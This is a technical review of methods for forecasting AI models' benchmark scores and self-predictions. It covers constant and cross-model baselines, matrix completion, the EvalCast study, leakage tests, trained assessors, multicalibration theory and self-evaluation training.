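Many predictors fail to beat a constant forecast, even though that is a low standard. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to forecast its success on software tasks, its forecasts had a skill of −0.7 over its base rate. A predictor can also discriminate well and still have negative skill. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. One analysis counted a trial as stopped only if the stated reason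 was that the treatment did not work, which left 94% of trials in the completed group. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.089, compared with 0.057 for always forecasting the completion rate of older trials, which gave it a skill of −0.56. Platt scaling reduced its Brier score to 0.041 and raised its skill to 0.28.

The target's past average is an important baseline when a study covers several targets. A predictor that can distinguish strong systems from weak ones will beat a single constant, even if it cannot predict which items any of them will fail. With only one target, the past average is just another constant.

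### Sentinel metrics in machine translation

Research on machine translation shows how well an input-only baseline can do. Researchers test an automatic metric, a program that rates translations, by correlating its ratings with those of professional annotators, who mark each error and its severity. The 2024 round of WMT, an annual contest in this field, included three "sentinel" metrics. Perrella and colleagues designed these to check whether the test was fair and trained them on human ratings from earlier years. Each sentinel received only part of the material. One received the source text, another a reference translation, and the third the translation to be rated, without the source.

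The source-only sentinel never receives a translation, so it gives every translation of a passage the same rating. Even so, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.26 between the sentinel's ratings and human ratings for English to German when all translations were pooled. BLEU, a long-established metric that compares a translation's wording with a reference, reached only 0.15. The sentinel ranked 13th of 26 metrics. It probably did this well because most systems make more errors on hard passages, and past ratings contain enough information to recognise such passages. When the researchers instead computed a correlation within each passage and averaged the results, the sentinel scored exactly 0.

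A language model that forecasts scores from the questions alone, or that receives the target's name but doesn't use it, is in the same position as this sentinel. Its forecasts could correlate fairly well with the target's actual scores over a mixed set of questions.

DiIanni and Deutsch proposed a measure that gives metrics no credit for recognising hard passages. For every pair of translations of the same passage, it calculates the difference between the metric's two ratings and the difference between the two human ratings. It computes a single Pearson correlation over the differences from all passages. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers all the ratings for a passage by the same amount. The source-only and reference-only sentinels scored 0, while the best metric, XCOMET, fell only from 0.46 to 0.44.

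Pooling the differences also avoids a weakness of averaging separate correlations. If all but one of a passage's translations are perfect, a trivial error in the other one becomes an outlier and dominates the correlation for that passage. The new measure is still sensitive to outliers, but it defines them relative to all the passages together.

The third sentinel received the translation but not the source, so it could detect clumsy language but could not check the meaning. Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties, which compares translations of the same passage, still ranked it sixth, ahead of full metrics such as COMET-22. The new measure placed it 16th. DiIanni and Deutsch suggest that it mostly detects errors of fluency and style, which may be numerous but carry little weight in the human ratings. Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so the lower position does not prove that the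 new measure is better. But the result shows that removing the effect of item difficulty can leave other shortcuts in place.

### From the cross-model mean to matrix completion

By itself, the cross-model mean is too low for a strong target and too high for a weak one. A simple correction adds the target's usual lead or deficit:

forecast = other systems' average on this item + (target's average on past items − other systems' average on past items)

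Suppose the other systems average 50 on an item, and the target has averaged 60 where they averaged 55. The baseline adds the target's usual 5-point lead and forecasts 55. If the target then scores 70, the remaining 15 points are specific to that target on that item. A predictor with the same information can consistently beat this baseline only by predicting some of these differences. The baseline is just as necessary when a model predicts its own scores.

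Matrix completion goes further by using similarities between systems and between benchmarks. It arranges the scores in a grid with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, and estimates the empty cells. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the term only when the target system has no responses on the task being predicted. The forecast then has to come from the target's results on other tasks and other systems' results on this one.

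*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a simple method for predicting a system's missing benchmark score from its known ones. The method converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, and measures how strongly the benchmarks correlate across systems. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark correlate at 0.8, and the target system is 1.5 standard deviations above average in mathematics. Its expected coding score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. If coding scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the forecast is 62. When several scores are known, the method weights them according to their correlations with the missing score and with each other.

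Another approach is matrix factorisation, which gives each system a short list of strengths and each benchmark a matching list of weights. For a system with strengths of 0.9 and 0.5 and a benchmark with weights of 60 and 40, the forecast is 0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 74. The method finds the strengths and weights that best reproduce the known scores, then uses them to predict the missing ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, applied a version of this to models that process both images and text. Their version draws many plausible sets of strengths and weights, and treats a forecast as uncertain if it varies a lot between sets. Running the tests with the most uncertain forecasts first quickly reduced the prediction errors.

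More complicated methods do not always predict scores better. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, a related form of matrix completion was not significantly better than the correlation-based method, and a pretrained program for filling in missing data was far worse.

To test any of these methods, researchers have to hide known scores and predict them. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reveals a model's scores on 1 to 15 selected benchmarks and checks the forecasts for its other known scores. The errors may be larger for scores that are actually missing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented in the public scores it collected. Those scores also came from both developers and independent testers, who may have used different prompts, settings and benchmark versions.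 Some of the variation in the scores is therefore due to differences in testing rather than differences between models.

The cross-model mean and matrix completion both require other systems' scores on the benchmark. Those scores don't exist while a benchmark is still being designed, so a language model that predicts scores from its description has far weaker baselines to beat.

### EvalCast: forecasting scores from a description

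Park and colleagues studied this situation with EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 pairs of a task description and a score from about 1,500 research papers. All the scores belong to GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, so that the pairs differ mainly in the task. They converted different kinds of score, such as accuracy and word overlap with a reference text, to a common scale from 0 to 100.

GPT-5-mini wrote the descriptions from the papers, covering the task, the source of the data, the scoring method, features that might make the task easy or hard, and how the researchers had prompted the target. Annotators compared 60 descriptions with the papers to check for dataset names and results. They found that 59 left out the names and none revealed the score. The annotators rated how well the descriptions preserved detail at 3.94 out of 5.

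Two features of this procedure could have made the forecasts easier than they would be in practice. First, GPT-5-mini was given the actual score to help it find the right result in the paper, so the details it chose could have hinted at the score. Second, a description of a finished study can include facts that a benchmark's designer would not yet have. For example, one description covered word puzzles that callers to a radio programme solve on air, and it stated that these were easier than the programme's weekly puzzles, which listeners have all week to think about. The predictor forecast that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the on-air puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones, and it actually solved 65% and 6%.

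The main results below include skill over the average-score baseline, calculated from the errors. The 2025 records come from papers published after the predictors' training data ended.

| Predictor | Mean error, 2023–2024 | Mean error, 2025 | Correlation, 2025 | Skill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 | | 0 |
| Scores of tasks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
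| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 15.0 | 15.5 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 22.9 | 22.5 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | 19.5 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

GPT-5 removed about a third of the error, and finding tasks with similar descriptions removed much less. But GPT-5's mean error of 14.8 points is still too large to tell whether a target will score 60 or 75. Forecasts can also correlate with actual scores without being more accurate than a constant. For 2023–2024, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.44 with the scores but a larger mean error than the constant.

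The constant baseline has an advantage because it is the average of the scores being forecast, which nobody could have known beforehand. It is also weak in two ways. The median would have given an absolute error at least as small, and a single value ignores that some kinds of score are usually lower than others. GPT-5 was told which kind of score to forecast, so part of its skill may come from knowing the typical range for that kind.

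GPT-5's reported correlation of 0.62 may be too low. Park and colleagues also divided the 2025 records by target, peer-review status and whether the dataset was new. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.73 in every group, which is hard to reconcile with 0.62 overall.

### Ordering tasks, and a comparison with people

Park and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two results was higher. Both results in a pair came from the same paper and had the same dataset, target, kind of score and prompting method, but they covered different subsets of the data. Knowing a score's typical range doesn't help with these comparisons, because it is the same for both subsets. GPT-5 ordered the pairs correctly much more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and did better when the true scores were further apart. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5's,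 although its mean error was only four to five points larger. A benchmark designer could not use the gaps between true scores to decide which forecasts to trust, because calculating them requires the actual results.

These results don't show that GPT-5 predicted anything specific to GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A subset that is hard for GPT-4o is probably hard for most language models, and the study did not compare the forecasts with the average score across models. This gap may not matter to a designer who wants to know which version of a benchmark will be harder, but it would matter to someone choosing between two systems.

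In a pilot study, seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each forecast 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. They could not look anything up and aimed to spend two or three minutes on each score. Their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score, giving a skill of 0.10. Their forecasts correlated with the true scores at 0.40. GPT-5 had a smaller error on the same items. With so few participants and so little time per item, the pilot gives only a rough idea of how hard the task is for people.

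Park and colleagues also tested what the forecasts depend on by changing only the number of possible answers, from 2 up to 20, in 50 descriptions of classification or multiple-choice tasks. The forecasts tended to fall as the number rose in all 50 cases, by an average of 15.6 points. Nobody ran the altered tasks, so the true effect is unknown. Among the 100 largest errors in forecasting accuracy, the most common fault, at 34%, was staying too close to the score expected from guessing. Another 32% came from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning.

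### Testing for leakage

A predictor can also beat a baseline through leakage, by recalling published scores from its training data. Park and colleagues guarded against this by anonymising the descriptions and including results published after the training data ended. GPT-5's error was almost the same for results from 2025 as for those from earlier years, which suggests that it was not mainly recalling published scores.

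A paper's date is only a partial safeguard, however. Of the 1,523 records from 2025, 974 used a dataset from an earlier paper, and someone may already have published similar results for GPT-4 on it. Any such results don't seem to have helped GPT-5 much, since its mean error was 14.7 points on these datasets and 15.1 on datasets introduced in the same paper as the result.

Giving a predictor web access can also cause leakage. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's built-in search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, even though the descriptions contained no names. They then switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. It reduced GPT-5's error only slightly, from 14.7 points without search to 14.0, and increased Qwen3-32B's from 19.6 to 20.8.

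In a stricter test, the researchers collected new papers as they appeared from 5 to 23 September 2025, after GPT-5's release, and made forecasts before search engines had indexed them. On 79 results from 52 papers, GPT-5 without search had a mean error of 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average score. That is a skill of 0.41, slightly higher than in the main test. The sample is small, but this is the study's best evidence that GPT-5's skill did not depend on leaked scores.

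### What a cutoff date can miss

Fezzi's study of cancer trials covers a different kind of outcome, but it tests leakage more directly. Trials suit this test because the public registry keeps every dated version of each record. The main sample was 675 trials that began after 2015, 75% of which were completed. The predictions came from two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 when the prompt included the full registry record.

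Some of the leakage was in the prompt. The record of a finished trial gives the number of patients who actually enrolled, and a trial that stops early usually enrols fewer than planned. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment had an AUROC of 0.755 by itself. Planned enrolment, the only figure available when a trial begins, was no use as a predictor, with an AUROC of 0.455. Fezzi also trained a program based on decision trees on older trials, as a baseline that could not have memorised the test cases. Removing the actual enrolment figure lowered this baseline's AUROC from 0.716 to 0.556, but lowered the language models' AUROCs by only 0.02 to 0.05.

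Fezzi then tested for recall by removing the title, registry number and enrolment figure and asking each model to identify the trial. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Such a number is practically impossible to guess from a trial's design, so removing these details had not made the trials anonymous. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was uninformative because they answered yes for 89 to 99% of trials.

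The reverse test gave each model only the registry number and title. Claude's AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.899 when it received the trial's design without enrolment, and the differences for the other models were similarly small. The design details made no measurable difference once a model could identify the trial. Both tests would be easy to adapt to forecasts of AI scores by asking the predictor to name a benchmark from an anonymous description, or to forecast a score from the benchmark's name alone.

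Fezzi also showed that splitting cases by date can give false reassurance. Without enrolment, Claude's AUROC was 0.915 on trials whose results were posted by 2022 and 0.886 on those posted from 2025 onwards. The decision-tree program, with enrolment, fell from 0.789 to 0.550 between the same periods. These results seem to show that the newer trials were harder and that Claude did well without relying on memory.

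That interpretation is wrong, because every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's training data ended in June 2026. Claude also identified 66% of the newest group by number. The decision-tree program did worse on that group because enrolment no longer indicated the outcome. The stopped trials in the newest group had run longer and had a median of 358 patients, compared with 63 in the oldest group. The relevant date is when an outcome first became known, which may be long before the results were posted. Similarly, an AI system's score may appear on a public leaderboard before any paper reports it.

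For a fairer test, Fezzi collected 136 other trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped after GPT-5.5's training data ended on 1 December 2025. All four models did worse:

| Model | AUROC, main sample without enrolment | AUROC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

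The drop could mean that the models had relied on memory, or that the later trials were harder to forecast. The new cutoff was also imperfect, because 27 of the 136 trials had reached their main completion date before 2024, and some of their outcomes may have been public long before the registry changed their status.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps to separate memory from difficulty. Claude's training data ended about six months after GPT-5.5's, and 93 of the trials were resolved between the two cutoffs. If remembered outcomes explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been largest on those trials, but it was 0.01, compared with 0.24 on the 43 trials resolved after both cutoffs. The difference was statistically significant, but only nine of the 43 trials had stopped, and Fezzi thinks the 0.24 lead is probably partly noise. Both models could also still have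 remembered some outcomes, because the comparison only measures the gap between them.

On the 136 later trials, Claude was clearly better than guessing, with an AUROC whose 95% interval was 0.64 to 0.80. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of the decision-tree program without enrolment, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.01 to 0.31.

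## Predictors trained on past scores

Most of the language models described so far forecast scores without being trained to do so. An assessor is a separate model that learns to forecast scores from records of which system attempted which item and what score it got. It can forecast scores on new items without running the target system. The models that Xiao and colleagues trained to forecast correct answers on MMLU were assessors in this sense.

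### How to train an assessor

1. Run one or more systems on a set of items and grade every answer.
2. Describe each item in numbers. A common choice is an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. If the records cover several systems, describe each system in numbers too.
4. Make one row for each pair of system and item, containing both descriptions and the score.
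5. Set some items aside, fit a statistical model to the other rows, and compare its forecasts with the scores on the items set aside.

A specific assessor learns from one target's results and can skip the third step. A generic assessor covers several systems.

The last step has to divide the data by item, not by row. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) trained assessors for programs that predict values such as house prices from tables of data. They ran up to 255 versions of these programs on each item, so each item appeared in many rows. Dividing the rows at random would have let an assessor learn from other versions' results that a test item was hard, information that wouldn't be available for a new item.

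### What the loss rewards

The loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, determines what the forecasts mean. Suppose a target answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly, and the assessor can't tell these questions apart. As with the constant baselines described earlier, the best forecast is the average, 0.7, under squared error and the median, 1, under absolute error. An assessor trained on absolute error would look badly overconfident on a calibration plot, even if training had worked as intended.

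Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also lowest at 0.7, but it penalizes confident mistakes more than squared error does. If the target fails, the log loss is 3.8 times as large for a forecast of 0.99 as for a forecast of 0.7, while the squared error is only twice as large.

An assessor can also learn a transformed score and convert its forecasts back afterwards. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted to forecast the squared error of each prediction program. Squared error gives great weight to rare, large mistakes, which are often the hardest to foresee, so they tried a logistic version of the error that levels off. A mistake ten times the average size counts 100 times as much as an average one when squared, but only about twice as much on the logistic scale. They compared assessors on 10 datasets by the Spearman correlation between forecast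 and actual errors. With one common type of assessor, learning the logistic error had eight more wins than losses against learning the squared error directly.

Assessors trained on signed errors, which also record whether a program's prediction was too high or too low, did worse at forecasting the size of the error than assessors trained on errors without the sign. If a program is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, its average signed error is 0, so an assessor that learns this average will forecast no error.

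These comparisons concern only order, and converting forecasts back can distort their values. Suppose a program's errors on similar items are 1 half the time and 3 the other half, and its overall average error is 2. Its mean squared error is 5, but averaging the two logistic errors and converting the result back gives only about 3.5.

### Forecasting a new system from 100 items

Training a specific assessor requires many graded answers from its target, and developers often replace their models. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) reduced the number of answers needed by describing each system through its results on a small set of reference items.

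The description is a list of ones and zeros that shows which reference items the system got right. A generic assessor learns from earlier systems' results to predict success on a question from this list and the question's embedding. A new system then has to answer only the reference items. In most of the best versions, the assessor received the question's similarity to each reference item instead of the question's embedding, so the assessor could learn that systems tend to succeed on questions similar to those they have already got right.

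The researchers used two collections of tests. The larger one had 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets, answered by 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on older models and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 reference items, and choosing these at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Each specific assessor used about 26,000 of its target's results. The specific assessors had a higher AUROC when the test and training questions came from the same datasets, but the gap was generally small.

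The generic assessor also nearly always matched or beat two simpler methods on these familiar datasets. One was trained only on the new system's 100 results. The other was trained only on earlier systems, so it could predict only how hard a question is for systems in general. The reference results therefore added some information about the new system. Part of the AUROC may still come from recognising which of the 22 datasets a question belongs to, since some datasets were much harder than others.

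Results were much worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues held out whole kinds of task, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. No method was consistently best, and even specific assessors did poorly on some held-out tasks. They suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks, and that embeddings may not capture what makes a question difficult. An embedding mainly reflects what a text is about, and two questions on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty.

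### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced embeddings with ratings of difficulty. They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. For example, a question with ten easy additions requires no more mathematical ability than a question with one, but it gives the target more chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which depends on features such as multiple-choice options.

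GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, and their consensus ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. For each of 15 target models, the researchers then trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the model's success from the 19 numbers. They compared this predictor with a random forest that used embeddings and with a Llama model fine-tuned (trained further) on the text of the questions.

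The table shows averages over the 15 targets, with more weight on the more accurate ones. New tasks and new benchmarks were absent from the training data.

| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Familiar tasks | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
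| New tasks | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| New benchmarks | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked the questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, but they gave better-calibrated probabilities. On new benchmarks, they were better on both ranking and calibration. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training a predictor on the ratings took four seconds per target, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. All three methods forecast the same targets on the same questions, so unpredictable targets can't be the only reason embeddings did poorly.

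The embedding-based assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, and for GPT-4o it was only 0.398. The assessor may have learned links between topics and success that reversed on other benchmarks. The test's design could also have lowered the AUROC. Holding out an easy benchmark removes many successes from the training data and so lowers the forecasts for that benchmark, while holding out a hard one raises them. If the researchers pooled the forecasts from all the held-out benchmarks, an assessor that had learned little beyond the average success rate in its training data would score below 0.5.

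The demand-based assessor was also less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1 but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to gaps in the training data, including too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the targets, and its results were the most predictable. This is probably not because it rated the questions, since its results were also the easiest to predict with the two methods that didn't use the ratings. But the ratings describe only the questions, so you can't tell from a high AUROC how much an assessor has learned about its own target. Testing an assessor on a target it wasn't trained on would help to measure this.

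### When a second predictor beats stated uncertainty

A target that states its own probability of success already provides a forecast, and that forecast implies an estimate of its own error. If the stated probability p is correct, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves when a second predictor can improve on this estimate.

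Suppose a model gives every task an 80% chance of success. Half are coding tasks, of which 95% succeed, and half are medical questions, of which 65% succeed. The overall success rate is 80%, so the model is calibrated, and its average squared error is 0.16, as its forecasts imply. But the average squared error is 0.07 for coding and 0.25 for medicine. A second predictor that recognises the subject can forecast those two values, which are more accurate than the 0.16 the model's forecasts imply for both subjects.

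The same information would also improve the original forecasts, by changing them to 95% for coding and 65% for medicine. The theorem makes this connection general. A second predictor can beat the model's own estimates of its error only if the model is miscalibrated within some group of cases that the second predictor can recognise. Multicalibration is the property of being calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and Gollakota and colleagues measure violations of it as:

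violation = |average of (outcome − forecast) × weight|

The weight for each case lies between −1 and 1 and can depend only on what the second predictor sees. The second predictor's advantage is the mean squared error of the model's estimates of its own errors, minus that of the second predictor's estimates. If the advantage is *a*, weighting each case by the difference between the two estimates multiplied by 1 − 2*p* gives a violation of at least *a*/2. Conversely, if weights of this form give a violation of *b*, one can build a second predictor with an advantage of at least *b*². In the example, both the advantage and the violation are 0.0081.

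The second predictor's information determines which groups matter. If it has only the stated probabilities, it can gain only from ordinary miscalibration. If it also has the question, it can gain from miscalibration within subjects or other kinds of question. It may also have information the model lacks. For example, a hospital that uses a model to read X-rays may have the patient's medical history. Even a model that makes the best possible use of the X-ray can be miscalibrated among patients with a particular history.

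The check cannot detect miscalibration in forecasts of 50%, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. Such a forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether the target succeeds or fails, so a model that always predicts 50% estimates its error perfectly, however badly calibrated it is. Repeating the check with a loss that misses miscalibration at a different forecast value avoids the problem.

The researchers tested the theory with six kinds of prediction program on two tables of banking data, using 13 groups of customers in one and 15 in the other. Second predictors improved most on programs that were poorly calibrated in at least one group, and improved almost not at all on logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated. The experiments did not include language models, but the coding studies described earlier found them often overconfident, so a second predictor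 could help.

### Does a report card add more than the commonest grade?

In the example above, telling the model its success rate in each subject would have corrected its forecasts. Ashley and colleagues tried something similar. They had 11 models forecast whether a judge model would grade their answers great, ok or bad, first with no help and then with a report card showing each model's most common grade on each dataset. They also fine-tuned four small models on questions paired with the judge's grades, so that these models could forecast without a report card.

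With no help, the small models typically did no better than random guessing, and reasoning models often did better than others. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four small models across the five datasets.

| Model | With a report card | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
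| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 55% and 52%, but both figures come from one model. The median gain from the report card across all 11 models was 8 points. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest gain, 37 points. The card raised its accuracy on factual trivia by 67 points, so without the card it was right at most 33% of the time. That is no better than random guessing, even though the model was also the judge that assigned the grades.

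Copying the card, the shortcut described earlier, can raise a model's prediction accuracy without helping it tell its good answers from its bad ones. The accuracy charts include a line for random guessing but none for always giving the most common grade. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B's prediction accuracy rose by 91 points, from at most 9% to at least 91%. Its card read "bad" for that subject, and such a small model rarely solves competition problems, so always answering "bad" would probably have been about as accurate.

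Ashley and colleagues note that fine-tuning worked best for the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated on one value. Always giving the most common grade also works best for those models. The fine-tuned models saw the full question and could have learned more than the most common grade, but the reported accuracies don't show that they did. MobileLLM apparently didn't even copy the grade on its card. The card read "bad" for every dataset, yet MobileLLM's accuracy on scientific programming fell by 43 points when it received the card.

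The cards still generally helped when the researchers had a harsher judge model, GPT OSS 120B, give the grades. Shorter cards, which left out the dataset descriptions and the grades for individual university subjects, helped much less, as would be expected if the models mainly used the card to look up the grade for the matching dataset. Most models still beat random guessing on most datasets when the rubric was reversed to reward bad answers. Ashley and colleagues take this as a sign that the models also drew on some understanding of themselves or of the questions' difficulty, but they again did not compare the results with always guessing the most common grade.

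The size of the gains is also uncertain because the comparisons used different questions. Accuracy without help came from the 75% of questions used to make the cards and train the models, while the other results came from the remaining 25%. Competition mathematics had only eight test questions, so each one changed the accuracy by 12.5 points. It would be fairer to take the most common grade for each dataset and subject in the 75%, predict that grade for every matching question in the 25%, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with the models' accuracy on the same questions.

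### Self-Evaluation Elicitation

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained small models to forecast more detailed grades. The judge model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each small model forecast all five scores after writing its answer, so it was assessing finished work rather than predicting in advance. The researchers call their method Self-Evaluation Elicitation because they argue that models can largely do this already and training only has to bring the ability out.

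The method alternates two phases. The first uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence get 70% of the weight in the reward, and the accuracy of the model's forecasts gets 30%. In the second phase, the researchers replace the forecasts with the judge's scores and train the model to produce them. Only errors in the scores count here, so the model isn't trained to imitate the text of the answers. Most of the judge's scores fall in the middle, so the researchers choose answers with a wide range of scores.

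They repeated this cycle 15 times with the same 160 prompts. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model using only the first phase, on about 5,000 prompts, or about 31 times as many. The model wrote eight answers each time a prompt came up, so the judge graded roughly 19,200 answers for the new method and 80,000 for the comparison, or about four times as many.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on new prompts from four sources. The last two columns show the researchers' calibration measure converted to an approximate average error on the 0-to-9 scale.

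| Source of prompts | Calibration, untrained | First phase only | Both phases | Average error, untrained | Average error, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the average error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points, while the answers stayed as good or improved slightly. Better answers don't explain the whole gain, although they can be easier to forecast if their scores vary less. In a version without reinforcement learning, the quality of the answers to HelpSteer2 prompts hardly changed, but calibration still rose from 0.632 to 0.696.

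### What a near-constant forecast would earn

What the study calls calibration is a transformed mean absolute error, calculated for each answer over the five scores and then averaged over answers:

(1 − mean absolute error / 9)²

This measure doesn't test whether answers with a forecast of 7 actually average 7, and a predictor can do well on it without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Suppose the judge gives scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 equally often. Always forecasting 7 gives an average error of 1.2 and gets at least 0.75, more than the trained model got on HelpSteer2. Even if the judge used all ten scores equally often, always forecasting 5 would get at least 0.52. The untrained model got 0.517 on Arena-Hard and 0.504 on WildBench.

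The claim that the ability exists before training therefore needs a stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues compare the untrained model with random guessing, but the model could have learned which scores are typical from the scored examples in its prompt. On their other measure, the judge's score was among the untrained model's five most probable digits 77% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for a random choice of five. But a model that always gave the digits from 5 to 9 the highest probabilities would also do well if the judge rarely gave lower scores.

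The researchers recognised that a model could earn most of a linear reward by forecasting near the judge's average, so they squared the measure to prevent this. The first point of error lowers the squared reward by 0.21 and the fifth by only 0.11, although the researchers describe squaring as a way to put more pressure on large errors. Squaring discourages compromise in some cases because it favours exact hits. If the judge gives 2 or 8 equally often, always forecasting 5 earns 0.44, while always forecasting 2, or always 8, earns an average of 0.56. When most scores lie near the middle, though, a forecast near the middle is still the safest choice.

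Other results give better evidence that the trained model does more than repeat a typical score. The untrained model's accuracy dropped when the judge gave very high or very low scores, as it would for a predictor that stays near the middle. After both phases of training, the model stayed accurate across the range of scores. When the researchers chose answers for the second phase at random instead of balancing them by score, calibration fell by 0.009 to 0.024.

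Zhang and colleagues also had the answers graded by two judge models that weren't used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On HelpSteer2, calibration rose from 0.585 to 0.670 with Claude as the judge and from 0.651 to 0.709 with Gemini. The full method also beat the first phase alone with both judges on all four sources of prompts, and did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B. The forecasts therefore don't depend on how GPT-5.4 in particular grades answers. But knowledge of typical scores could carry over between judges as easily as an ability to assess quality, and the judges may share biases that people don't have. The study had no human ratings and only one training run for each condition. Correlating forecast and actual scores separately for each of the five qualities would show how well the model can tell its better answers from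 its worse ones, because a constant forecast would show no correlation.

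## Does a model predict itself better than others do?

Assessors forecast a target's scores from records of its past answers. A model that forecasts its own scores may have more information, because it will also produce the answers. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information a model has about itself that no outsider could get from the same evidence. If models have privileged access, a model's forecast of its own scores should be more accurate than a forecast by another model of equal skill.

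### The crossed design

The test needs two models, A and B, and four sets of predictions, because each model predicts its own scores and the other's. Suppose the predictions have these AUROCs:

| Predictor | Predicting A's scores | Predicting B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

A predicts both its own scores and B's scores better than B does, by 0.10 in each case. A's advantage on its own scores therefore reflects greater skill at prediction, not self-knowledge. Comparing A's two results with each other doesn't show self-knowledge either. Both A and B predict A's scores better than they predict B's, which means that A's scores are easier to predict.

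Self-advantage removes both effects:

self-advantage = ½ × (A on A + B on B − A on B − B on A)

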